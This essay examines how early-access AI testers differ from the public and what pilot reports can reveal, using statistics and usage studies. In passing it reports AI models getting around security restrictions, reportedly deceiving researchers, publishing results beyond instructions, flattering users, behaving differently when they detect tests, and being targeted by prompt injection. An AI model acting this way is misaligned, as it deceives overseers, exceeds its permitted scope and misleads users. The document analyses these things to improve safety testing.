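# How early-access testers of AI models differ from the general public, and what their reports can show

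## Who uses an AI model before the public does

AI companies usually let some people use a new model before releasing it to everyone. The company's own staff use it first, followed by selected businesses, software developers and enthusiasts, whose experience shows the company how the model performs in real work rather than on test questions. This limited use is called a pilot, and the organizations or people the company lets in, usually by invitation and under contract, are called early-access partners.

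Developers use pilots to help decide whether a model is ready, and some describe the results in the system card, the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes at release. How much a pilot can show depends on how closely its users resemble mass-market users, the general public who use a released AI product, free or paid. The resemblance matters most for behavioral problems, which are things a model does that its developer does not want, such as flattery, deception or reckless action, rather than a lack of skill. A partner's engineers will probably notice within an hour if a model writes broken code, but they could use it for months without seeing that it encourages a lonely person's delusions.

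### The usual stages

When developers use every stage, a new model goes first to their own staff, then to invited partners, opt-in testers, a small A/B test, and finally general release. Opt-in testers are members of the public who ask to try it early, for example through a waitlist or a paid tier. In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others get the old one, and the developer compares the results. Developers skip stages when that suits the product.

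Internal use can start weeks before anyone outside sees the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. According to that model's system card, Anthropic first held a 24-hour review of the model's behavior, its first such review, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff use the models for the work of an AI company. Examples in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, include translating safety-test prompts and adding a setting to the company's coding tool.

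At this stage, the developer can detect behavior too rare for any one user to expect to see. Anthropic monitored most of its internal traffic with automated tools and found that in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions (single outputs), the model got around a restriction to finish its task. In one case, a security rule blocked a command called "git", so the model stored the command's name under the letter G and used that instead.

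Internal testing can also stop a release. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced on September 28, 2026 that it was holding back a new model because its researchers had raised security concerns (Huamani, 2026, *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns*). The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

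At the partner stage, testers include business customers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it wrote that customers with early access had run their own tests. It named the payments company Stripe, which used the model on a huge codebase, and the trading firm IMC, which tried it on trading analysis. The people who judge models at such companies can be specialists, very different from a teenager who wants help with an essay. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) profiles Silas Alberti, a research executive who has tested nearly every Claude model inside the software-engineering agent that Cognition sells, and Nate Schmidt, whose job at the coding company Cursor is to evaluate new models on long engineering problems. Anthropic chose whom to feature, so the full set of partners may be more mixed.

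Anthropic knew less about how its partners used the model than about how its staff did. The system card describes written or spoken feedback from both groups, but automated monitoring only of internal traffic, so for outside users the company relied far more on what people chose to mention. Those users also worked with snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during development. Feedback on the earlier snapshots included more mentions of the model violating users' explicit constraints, so some pilot feedback concerns a model the public will never use.

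Some models are released only to partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for cyber defense and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

A/B tests include ordinary users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company at the time put ChatGPT updates through automated tests, hands-on trials by internal experts and safety checks, then ran an A/B test with a small number of users before launch. The A/B test gave OpenAI aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who wanted to give direct feedback.

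Those measures misled OpenAI in April 2025. Users in the test liked an update that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users or agree with them against the evidence. Some internal experts had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company finished the rollout on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong.

Anthropic could read most of what its staff did with a model, but its staff differ from the public about as much as any users do. OpenAI's A/B test reached members of the public but showed little more than whether they were pleased. This comparison covers only two companies, so it is weak evidence of a general trade-off between detailed information and representative users.

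### The Dots rollout

OpenAI's Dots are a current example of testing that people opt into by paying for a more expensive plan. Dots are agents inside ChatGPT that keep working between conversations and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. *Introducing dots* announced them on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), access went first to eligible subscribers aged 18 and over on the Pro plan and on a premium business plan. Large organizations got a test version that was off by default, and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had to wait. The underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market, so these subscribers were early users of a product rather than an unreleased model, but the same question arises about how well they represent the general public.

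Pro cost at least $100 a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company started with Pro subscribers because Dots need a lot of computing power and because a limited rollout would help the company and its users learn how people use them (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). The first reason is unrelated to getting a representative sample. In a press briefing, OpenAI described Pro subscribers as "the power user audience" and "really eager early adopters" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It also argued that, after working with them, it had a product that could scale to the needs of people on the $20 Plus plan.

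OpenAI had a check on that inference because it tried Dots with selected Plus subscribers in November, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Dent (2026) reported the trial on November 20 in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, and all Plus subscribers got access on December 2. Testing a product with people who are about to receive it gives much better evidence about them than two months with Pro subscribers, though this trial seems to have been short.

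In November, Forlini reported, OpenAI began to route some Dots tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, so Pro subscribers' early experience came partly from a different setup. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples of what the new users will do: catching a rise in an internet bill, claiming a refund on a television that has dropped in price, and watching for apartments. If Pro subscribers mostly gave their agents coding and business work, they did little testing of errands like these. ChatGPT's free plan was not on the December list.

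### Two ways for a problem to stay hidden

A pilot has an exposure gap when its users never create the situation that triggers a behavioral problem, so the problem goes unnoticed. If a model gives bad advice only when someone describes a personal crisis, a company that uses it to migrate code will not discover the problem.

A reporting gap opens later. The problem does appear in the pilot, but word of it fails to reach the developer or the public. An engineer might catch the model claiming to have run a test that it never ran, sigh, run the test by hand and tell nobody. Or the engineer tells the developer, and a confidentiality clause keeps everyone else from hearing. (The sycophantic update of April 2025 is neither case as far as the internal experts go. Their unease reached OpenAI, which gave it too little weight.)

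Both gaps fit into one formula:

expected reports = conversations × share that contain the trigger × chance of the behavior given the trigger × chance that someone reports it

The first three factors give the expected number of cases, and the fourth converts that number into an expected number of reports. An exposure gap means that the second factor is very small, and a reporting gap means that the fourth is small.

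The following example uses invented numbers. The table compares 20,000 conversations from a pilot with 20,000 from the public.

| | Partners' conversations | Public conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that contain the trigger | 0.02% | 2% |
| Conversations with the trigger | 4 | 400 |
| Chance of the behavior, given the trigger | 1% | 1% |
| Expected cases | 0.04 | 4 |
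| Chance that someone reports a case | 10% | 10% |
| Expected reports | 0.004 | 0.4 |

With 0.04 expected cases, the pilot has about a 4% chance of producing at least one, compared with about 98% for the public sample. The pilot would need 500,000 partner conversations to produce one case on average, and 5 million to produce one report. After release, ten million public conversations at the same rates would produce about 2,000 cases and 200 reports, even if the pilot had produced none.

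The example simplifies by holding the last two percentages equal for both groups. People who evaluate models for a living may well report more than a tenth of the problems they see. The chance of a report also depends on the problem. Someone who enjoys being flattered has no reason to complain and may even press the thumbs-up button, so for sycophancy the fourth factor, the chance of a report, could be close to zero in any group.

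### What a pilot with no cases can show

If nobody has seen the problem by the end of the pilot, the rule of three can be used to estimate how common it might still be. When something does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make it lower. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

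The same calculation shows how large a sample testers need to see a rare behavior. Anthropic's monitoring found several kinds of misbehavior in less than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 completions of similar work for a 95% chance that at least one case occurs, and they would still have to notice it.

For the invented pilot, 20,000 clean conversations put the limit at 0.015%, or about one conversation in 6,700. The true rate is 0.0002% among partners (0.02% × 1%), well under the limit, but 0.02% among the public (2% × 1%), which is over it. The statistics are correct, but the limit holds only for conversations like the ones in the sample, because the calculation doesn't account for who was talking or about what. To apply the limit to the public, a developer needs either a sample of public conversations or good reason to think the trigger is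 about as common in both groups.

More of the same data makes this worse. If the pilot ran to 200,000 conversations and still produced no case, which would happen about two times in three, the limit would fall to 0.0015%. That limit would look ten times more precise, but the public rate would be about 13 times higher.

A developer that waits for feedback instead of reading every conversation can count only the cases people report. If 20,000 conversations produce no reports, the rule puts the upper limit on the rate of reported cases at 0.015%. If people report one case in ten, the limit on actual cases is 0.15%, but a developer that does not know the reporting rate cannot make this correction.

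The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If twenty companies each hold a thousand similar conversations about their own code, those 20,000 conversations are not independent trials. At the extreme, where all of a company's conversations count as a single trial, n is 20 and the rule gives a limit of 15% (the exact figure is just under 14%). In a real pilot of this size, the effective n is somewhere between 20 and 20,000, depending on how much the conversations within each company resemble one another.

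## Three views of what partner testing shows about public use

After a pilot finds no problems, a developer still has to decide what the results show about public use. Developers who release their models in stages treat limited real use as evidence that no written test can supply. Some outside researchers want tests with ordinary people, especially those a system could hurt. A team at OpenAI would estimate a model's behavior from a representative sample of real conversations. Proponents of these views are mostly not responding to one another, and OpenAI has argued for two of the three.

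### The case for gradual release

OpenAI releases a system, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this approach on the company's view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, a developer could only practice for the jump by treating weaker systems as more dangerous than they looked, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. The company now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, and it argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

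OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to its models in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI earns money from deployment and so has an interest in praising it, but here it was admitting that its staff had often worried about the wrong things.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the best recent example. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, which the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole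 course of a task instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a developer should start with limited access, watch closely and be able to stop.

I think that is right as far as it goes, but the example supports monitored use more than it supports partners.

The users were OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI says it could identify the problems because the deployment was limited and monitored. A pilot at a company where nobody monitors the traffic meets only the first of those conditions.

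Anthropic gave a similar reason for a pilot with outside users. In August 2025 it offered 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan a browser extension that lets Claude click buttons and fill in forms. The main danger was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to trick the model into harmful actions such as deleting the user's messages. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, it had already run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and new defenses had cut the attackers' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. But its own testers could not reproduce all the requests people make, the the websites they visit and the malicious content they encounter, and the 29 scenarios included only attacks that somebody had already thought of.

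According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company now trains Claude on attacks from its own automated attackers, from outside specialists and from monitoring of real use. So real use did contribute attacks to train on, and the company again learned of them by monitoring.

Gradual release can also put a model in front of people with the expertise to assess its behavior. The evidence for this comes mostly from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes several discoveries by outside experts, including that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice and that certain "visual synonyms" got past the image generator DALL-E's defenses against sexual content. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such testers are especially valuable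 where no reliable benchmark exists yet. But these testers were looking for faults, while a partner is usually trying to get work done.

A small release also has the advantage of exposing fewer people to a model's risks. Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public over safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. OpenAI objected to making limited release the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users.

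A small release also reveals fewer problems. Suppose a problem affects one user in 5,000. A pilot with 1,000 typical users has about an 18% chance of including anyone affected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. The same problem would affect 100,000 of them.

Having few users also does not limit the harm when a model can act by itself. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model published a result outside the company, although its instructions were to post it only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

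### The case that partners are the wrong sample

In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for testing with ordinary people. They distinguish a system's immediate output, such as an inaccurate or toxic answer, from effects that build up as people use it, such as a change in their habits. A fixed set of questions can reveal a toxic answer without any users, but a test for changes in habits has to include the people who use the system, because those changes depend on what they do with the answers.

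Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests, in which researchers observe hundreds or thousands of people using a system over days or weeks. They say developers can run these tests before deployment. They also want members of the public to join red teaming, because people without special training may find failures that experts do not anticipate, such as failures across cultures and languages. For choosing whom to involve, they point to an Alan Turing Institute workbook that starts by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) likewise calls for tests that capture how diverse groups of users interact with AI, since some behavior appears only in sustained use.

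Both papers criticize standard tests rather than partner pilots, so extending their criticism to partners is an inference, though a fairly small one. If experts overlook failures because they do not live or write like the people who encounter those failures, a partner's engineers will probably overlook them too. If the engineers don't report such failures, that is then weak evidence that the failures are rare.

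The way developers choose testers makes this worse. For its Gemini app's tester program, Google is looking for "power users" who enjoy testing new technology, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic wanted people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. It blocked some categories of website, including financial services, and advised testers to avoid sites that involve financial, legal or medical information. These precautions were sensible, but they removed many of the situations in which a mistake would harm an ordinary user most. If a pilot with these rules finds few problems, that is very little evidence of how the extension will work for someone who later uses it to sort out medical bills.

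Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI partly agree, writing that red teaming is not a panacea and that developers need to do more to include the public's views on how models should behave. After the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that no single default personality could suit all its users "across every culture and context".

Adding more outside testers does not by itself make the sample representative of the public. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, 2026). Such groups may be more independent than business customers, but professional evaluators are not much more like the general public than professional programmers are.

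The weak point of the wrong-sample position is practical. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people see this sort of work as slow and expensive compared with benchmarks, and that nobody has built the infrastructure for it. Their paper also argues a position rather than reporting an experiment, so it doesn't show how many problems a field test would find that a pilot would miss.

### The case for sampling real conversations

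Even with a better panel of testers, somebody has to choose who is on it and what they try. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid most of those choices.

They argue that most pre-release tests cover too few situations, contain an unrepresentative mix of them, and are easy to recognize as tests. When they had GPT-5.2 sort tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the material in every group of standard tests as a test, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would with a real user, so good test results can be misleading.

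Their remedy is to take a representative sample of past conversations, have the unreleased model write the next reply in each, and count the problems. Nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble, because the sample contains them in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Covering more situations requires running more conversations and having a reliable way to spot problems in the replies. The developer can also compare the resulting rate with the real one after release, whereas a partner's remark that the model feels reliable is much harder to prove wrong.

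Williams and colleagues direct this criticism at written tests, and only part of it applies to pilots. Partners also cover a limited and unrepresentative mix of situations, but they bring real work, which should look much less like a test, unless they spend the pilot trying the model out. Many partners do test new models informally, and the real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests came largely from people doing that or asking for help with schoolwork.

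The sample also represents only part of the use of OpenAI's models. It came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which developers build on OpenAI's models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their rates best describe the traffic that remained. That traffic is consumer chat and omits most of the kinds of use that business partners contribute.

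### Where the views fit together

OpenAI's case for simulation, published on June 16, 2026, is consistent with its latest defense of gradual release, published on July 20. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls the method "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming and other targeted tests. In the company's experiments, the method could not be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so testers still have to search deliberately for failures that are rare but disastrous.

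A pilot or a red team can find a kind of failure that nobody had listed. Once the developer has defined it, a representative sample can show how common it is likely to be. Schwartz and colleagues divide the work similarly, with red teaming to identify failures and field tests to measure how much they occur in regular use. A partner's report of one strange episode is therefore useful, even if the rate among partners doesn't indicate the rate among the public.

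Field tests would still be needed to measure effects that build up over time. OpenAI's simulation generates a single reply, so it cannot show how three weeks of flattery affect a person. The company found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but it was estimating how often the model misbehaves, not how people change. Long-term effects matter particularly for sycophancy, since OpenAI said that in the April 2025 update it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

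### Whether different users change the rate of serious problems

People who accept all of this can still disagree about how much to trust a pilot that reports no serious problems. A developer that finds such a pilot reassuring assumes that a serious problem would occur among partners about as often as among the public.

That looks false for sycophancy. The blogger Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study of people who ask Claude for personal guidance, which found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. A trading firm's pilot will contain few conversations of either kind. But these figures count sycophantic conversations, not people harmed, so they don't show how much the rate of serious problems differs.

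Other failures may depend much less on who the user is. OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions when something blocked its task, and software engineers routinely give models tasks with obstacles. For failures like that, a pilot at a software company could be a harsher test than general release.

There is also some evidence against the idea that every difference between users matters a great deal. When Williams and colleagues used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, their estimates for most types of problem were still, on average, within a factor of three of the real rates. But both sets were chats with ChatGPT, so they are probably far more alike than a household's conversations and a trading firm's code.

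### Whether partners report what they see

A skilled observer is useful only if they report what they see. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI instructed each of its outside red teamers to document their findings, usually in a set format that could include a risk rating. Anthropic was much less strict with participants in the Chrome pilot, telling them it hoped they would share their feedback.

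Developers can choose testers who like giving feedback, as Google does. This probably narrows the reporting gap by making testers more likely to report a problem, but it also widens the exposure gap because these testers are less like the general public.

Even an attentive tester may not describe a problem in a way that leads to a fix. According to OpenAI, none of its expert testers explicitly flagged sycophancy before the sycophantic update, and some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. The launch process also had no specific test for sycophancy. If experienced model designers inside the company described the problem too vaguely to prompt a fix, a customer's comment that the model had become a bit gushing probably wouldn't have prompted one either.

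Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access gives testers an unfair advantage in research or business. They draw no conclusion about reporting, but a partner that values this advantage might hesitate to complain.

A developer would have to count the problems in partners' traffic and compare them with the reports partners filed to settle the matter. Neither OpenAI's account of its long-running model nor Anthropic's account of the Chrome pilot includes that comparison.

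### Whether developers can close the gap before release

Schwartz and colleagues are fairly hopeful that partner testing can show how the public will use a system, since a field test can let ordinary people try it before it goes on sale. OpenAI is less hopeful, and holds that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

The sycophancy case gives some support to OpenAI's pessimism. The company said afterwards that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. A sample of conversations from that earlier time would have contained too few requests of this kind. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method, noting that new tools, world events and even the season can change what people ask. Old conversations are a particularly poor guide to how people will use a new ability, because people who have never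 had an agent that can spend their money have left no record of how they would instruct it. A field test could supply that evidence, but it would cause a delay.

If some gap between partner testing and public use will always remain, the dispute is about the burden of proof. In March 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticized the company's essay on iterative deployment. He argued that it subtly tips OpenAI toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under a rule like that, a pilot that produces no reports of a problem counts in favor of release, even if its users could never have encountered it.

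If OpenAI is wrong about a model, its main protection is that it can pause the model or roll it back. After the sycophantic update, it changed ChatGPT's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Some people had been using the update since Thursday, and a rollback can't undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

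## Differences in tasks, languages and length of conversation

The size of a pilot's exposure gap depends on what its partners use the model for. The closest large-scale evidence comes from business customers and developers who use models already on sale. They are an imperfect stand-in for pilot partners, since someone evaluating a new model will probably test its limits more than an office worker who wants a memo shortened. But these customers and developers differ from the public so much that the comparison is still useful.

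### Work and private life

The main study of how the public uses ChatGPT appeared in September 2025. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations, using automated classifiers to sort the messages by topic, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that computer programming made up 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%.

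United Nations University treats the small shares for relationships and role-play as evidence that AI is not becoming people's therapist and companion. That may be right about the typical user, but 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages is about 48 million. A pilot of 20,000 messages with the same mix would contain about 380 such messages.

Partners' messages probably involve a very different mix of tasks from consumers' messages. Only 27% of consumer ChatGPT use was for work, whereas *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that work accounts for 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's office software. The paper's main sample was 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026, one per conversation, which GPT-4.1-mini classified. Almost a quarter of the prompts were requests to edit a text. In the consumer ChatGPT study, the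 figure was 10.6% of messages, according to *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, a post by one of the study's authors. Only a little over 2% of the Copilot prompts were small talk or entertainment.

About 10% of Copilot use was still personal. If a partner let its whole staff use a new model freely, 20,000 conversations might include 2,000 personal ones. Those may be less sensitive than the conversations people have at home, though, because people using an employer's account are probably more willing to ask about a holiday than a divorce.

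Business use is also broader than coding. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations using ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organizations, six months after each adopted it. More than half of active users used it for some documentation or technical writing in a given week, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Many also used it for research, legal questions, planning or sales. At the average firm, engineers and other technical staff were about 11% of weekly users, though the true share is probably higher because the researchers lacked usable job titles for some people.

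Among US public companies, adopters were typically larger than non-adopters and spent more on research. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Median research spending was $113.1 million for adopters and $9.9 million for non-adopters. Some of the "non-adopters" may use another company's AI, and the comparison excludes private firms.

Developers who build on a model through the API differ from the public more than office staff do. In its first comparison, in September 2025, Anthropic found that coding was prominent in both its consumer app and its API traffic, but more so in the API, which also had more office and administrative tasks. Coding work has since moved from the app to the API, and use of the app has become more varied, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). The ten most common tasks made up 19% of the app's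 traffic in February 2026, down from 24% in November 2025. The February sample was a million conversations from the app and the API over one week, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*.

People also supervise the model differently in the app and through the API. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that, in the November data, just over half of app conversations were collaborative, with the user learning, revising or getting feedback, while API use was mostly automated. In automated use, there may be nobody reading each reply who would notice if it was oddly flattering.

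Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which samples conversations continuously, found that personal use in spring 2026 was about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% on weekends. These figures cover ordinary chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. The API and the coding tool Claude Code had lower shares of personal use. On weekends, people used Claude less for business letters and slide decks and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A partner that tests a model during office hours will therefore miss some of the most personal use, even if its employees are otherwise typical people.

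Claude's users also differ from the general public. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 of them, which was linked to their usage data, about 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The sample did not include infrequent users, and people chose whether to respond. On ChatGPT, by contrast, people with typically female names now account for most use worldwide, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A developer that tests a model on a representative sample of its own customers may still learn little about another developer's customers.

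### Developers who build for play

Role-play is common, alongside business use, on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers and individuals to hundreds of models from different companies. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed OpenRouter's traffic up to November 2025 and found that role-play made up about 52% of the text processed by open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models handled about a third of all OpenRouter traffic by late 2025, so their role-play alone was roughly a sixth of the total.

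Employees of OpenRouter and of Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors, wrote the study, and they have an interest in presenting the platform as representative. The topic figures start in May 2025 and come from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data for a discount. The role-play category also includes adult content. The study suggests open models attract this use because they have fewer content restrictions, so the share would probably be lower for a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

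The choice of early-access developers affects which uses a pilot covers. A company that makes a character-chat app could test a new model on more hours of role-play in a week than a hundred software firms would in a year. If none of the partners makes such an app, the pilot will produce almost no evidence about role-play, which is common on at least one large platform.

OpenRouter's figures are shares of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, so coding looks larger than it would in a count of messages. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Programming requests on the platform routinely contain over 20,000 tokens because developers include large parts of a codebase. One such request counts as much as 40 messages of 500 tokens each. The figures below use different units and categories, so only large differences between rows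 are meaningful.

| Users | Coding or technical help | Non-work use | Play and small talk | Left out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT, 2025 study | Programming: 4.2% of messages | About 73% | Games and role-play: 0.4% | Business accounts | United Nations University; Counts and colleagues |
| Claude chat and Cowork, spring 2026 | Code and technical work: about a sixth of conversations | Personal: 35% on weekdays, just under 50% on weekends | No separate figure | Claude Code and the API | Anthropic |
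| Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, February 2026 | Technical help: 14% of prompts | Personal: about 10% | A little over 2% | Schools, some European data, help inside documents | Counts and colleagues |
| OpenRouter, 2025 | Programming: over 50% of tokens by late 2025 | No figure | Role-play: about 52% of open models' tokens | Customers who go straight to a developer or run their own models | Aubakirova and colleagues |

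OpenAI now regularly publishes figures on consumer use. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 but leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. Comparing partners with the public requires combining several such sources, each with its own categories.

What people ask about also depends on their device. In Microsoft's *It's About Time* (2025), an analysis of 37.5 million Copilot conversations, health was the most common topic on phones in every month and at every hour. GeekWire (2025) reports that desktop users asked mainly about work and technical matters during business hours, and that Microsoft excluded business and school accounts. People use coding tools and browser extensions mostly at a desk, so people in pilots of those products will ask less about health.

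The gap in tasks may narrow as businesses use agents for more kinds of work. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that since February, weekly use of Codex had grown 108-fold among legal staff and 41-fold among recruiters, compared with fivefold among engineers. Such large increases usually start from a very small number. And when a lawyer uses an agent to review contracts, the pilot covers a new kind of work but still not personal use.

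### Whether early users come to resemble later ones

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found little evidence that enthusiasts' behavior predicts how everyone will behave once they get used to a product. They followed 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and compared them with a daily sample of all users who had joined in that period.

Across all users, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to write something rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Individual users barely changed their habits. Most of the shift came from new users, who used the chatbot differently from those who had joined earlier. The differences between heavy and light users were about ten times as large as the change in any one person, and were present from a user's first days.

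A developer can't count on a pilot's testers becoming typical if it runs longer, or assume that later users will be less demanding. How later users differ from early ones depends on the product. On Bing Copilot, newcomers did more complex tasks than the people before them, while Anthropic describes its early adopters as highly technical and its newest users as bringing work from lower-paid occupations.

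Some results from other companies seem to conflict with this. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. But the number of kinds a person has ever tried can only go up, and the sample left out anyone who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months got successful results more often than newcomers, even on the same kinds of task, and suggested that they had learned better habits. Hicke and Tomlinson's results suggest instead that the people who stay were better at it from the start. Under either explanation, experienced testers in a pilot will get better results than the newcomers who arrive after release.

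Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models. Opt-in testers make a similar exchange. Among light users, those active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Bing Copilot's. Creative writing made up 21.6% in WildChat and 3.5% in Bing Copilot, and travel made up 0.6% and 3.2%.

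They compared the whole mix of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between WildChat and Bing Copilot was 0.28 for Copilot's light users and 0.19 for its heaviest. WildChat's users therefore resembled power users more closely, probably because they found it through Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers. The Bing data cover only people with an English-language interface, and WildChat's users were identified by internet address, which is unreliable, but neither problem explains why so many more WildChat users wanted help with code.

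### Languages and countries

OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since July 2023, the user base has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users. These figures exclude people under 18 and organizations' accounts.

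Use also varies by country. Making and analyzing images and other media accounted for 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Anthropic has found that people in lower-income countries tend to hand Claude whole tasks more often than people in rich ones, even after it adjusts for the kind of task.

The partners that Anthropic chose to feature were mostly American software and finance companies, and many engineers write to a model in English whatever language they speak at home. This matters mainly if the model behaves differently across languages, because a pilot in English will then give false reassurance. Suppose that 20,000 pilot conversations produce no case of some problem, and that 1% of them are in Portuguese. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the problem's rate is 0.015% for the pilot as a whole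 but 1.5% for Portuguese, which has only 200 conversations. If only two conversations are in Burmese, they provide practically no evidence about the rate in that language.

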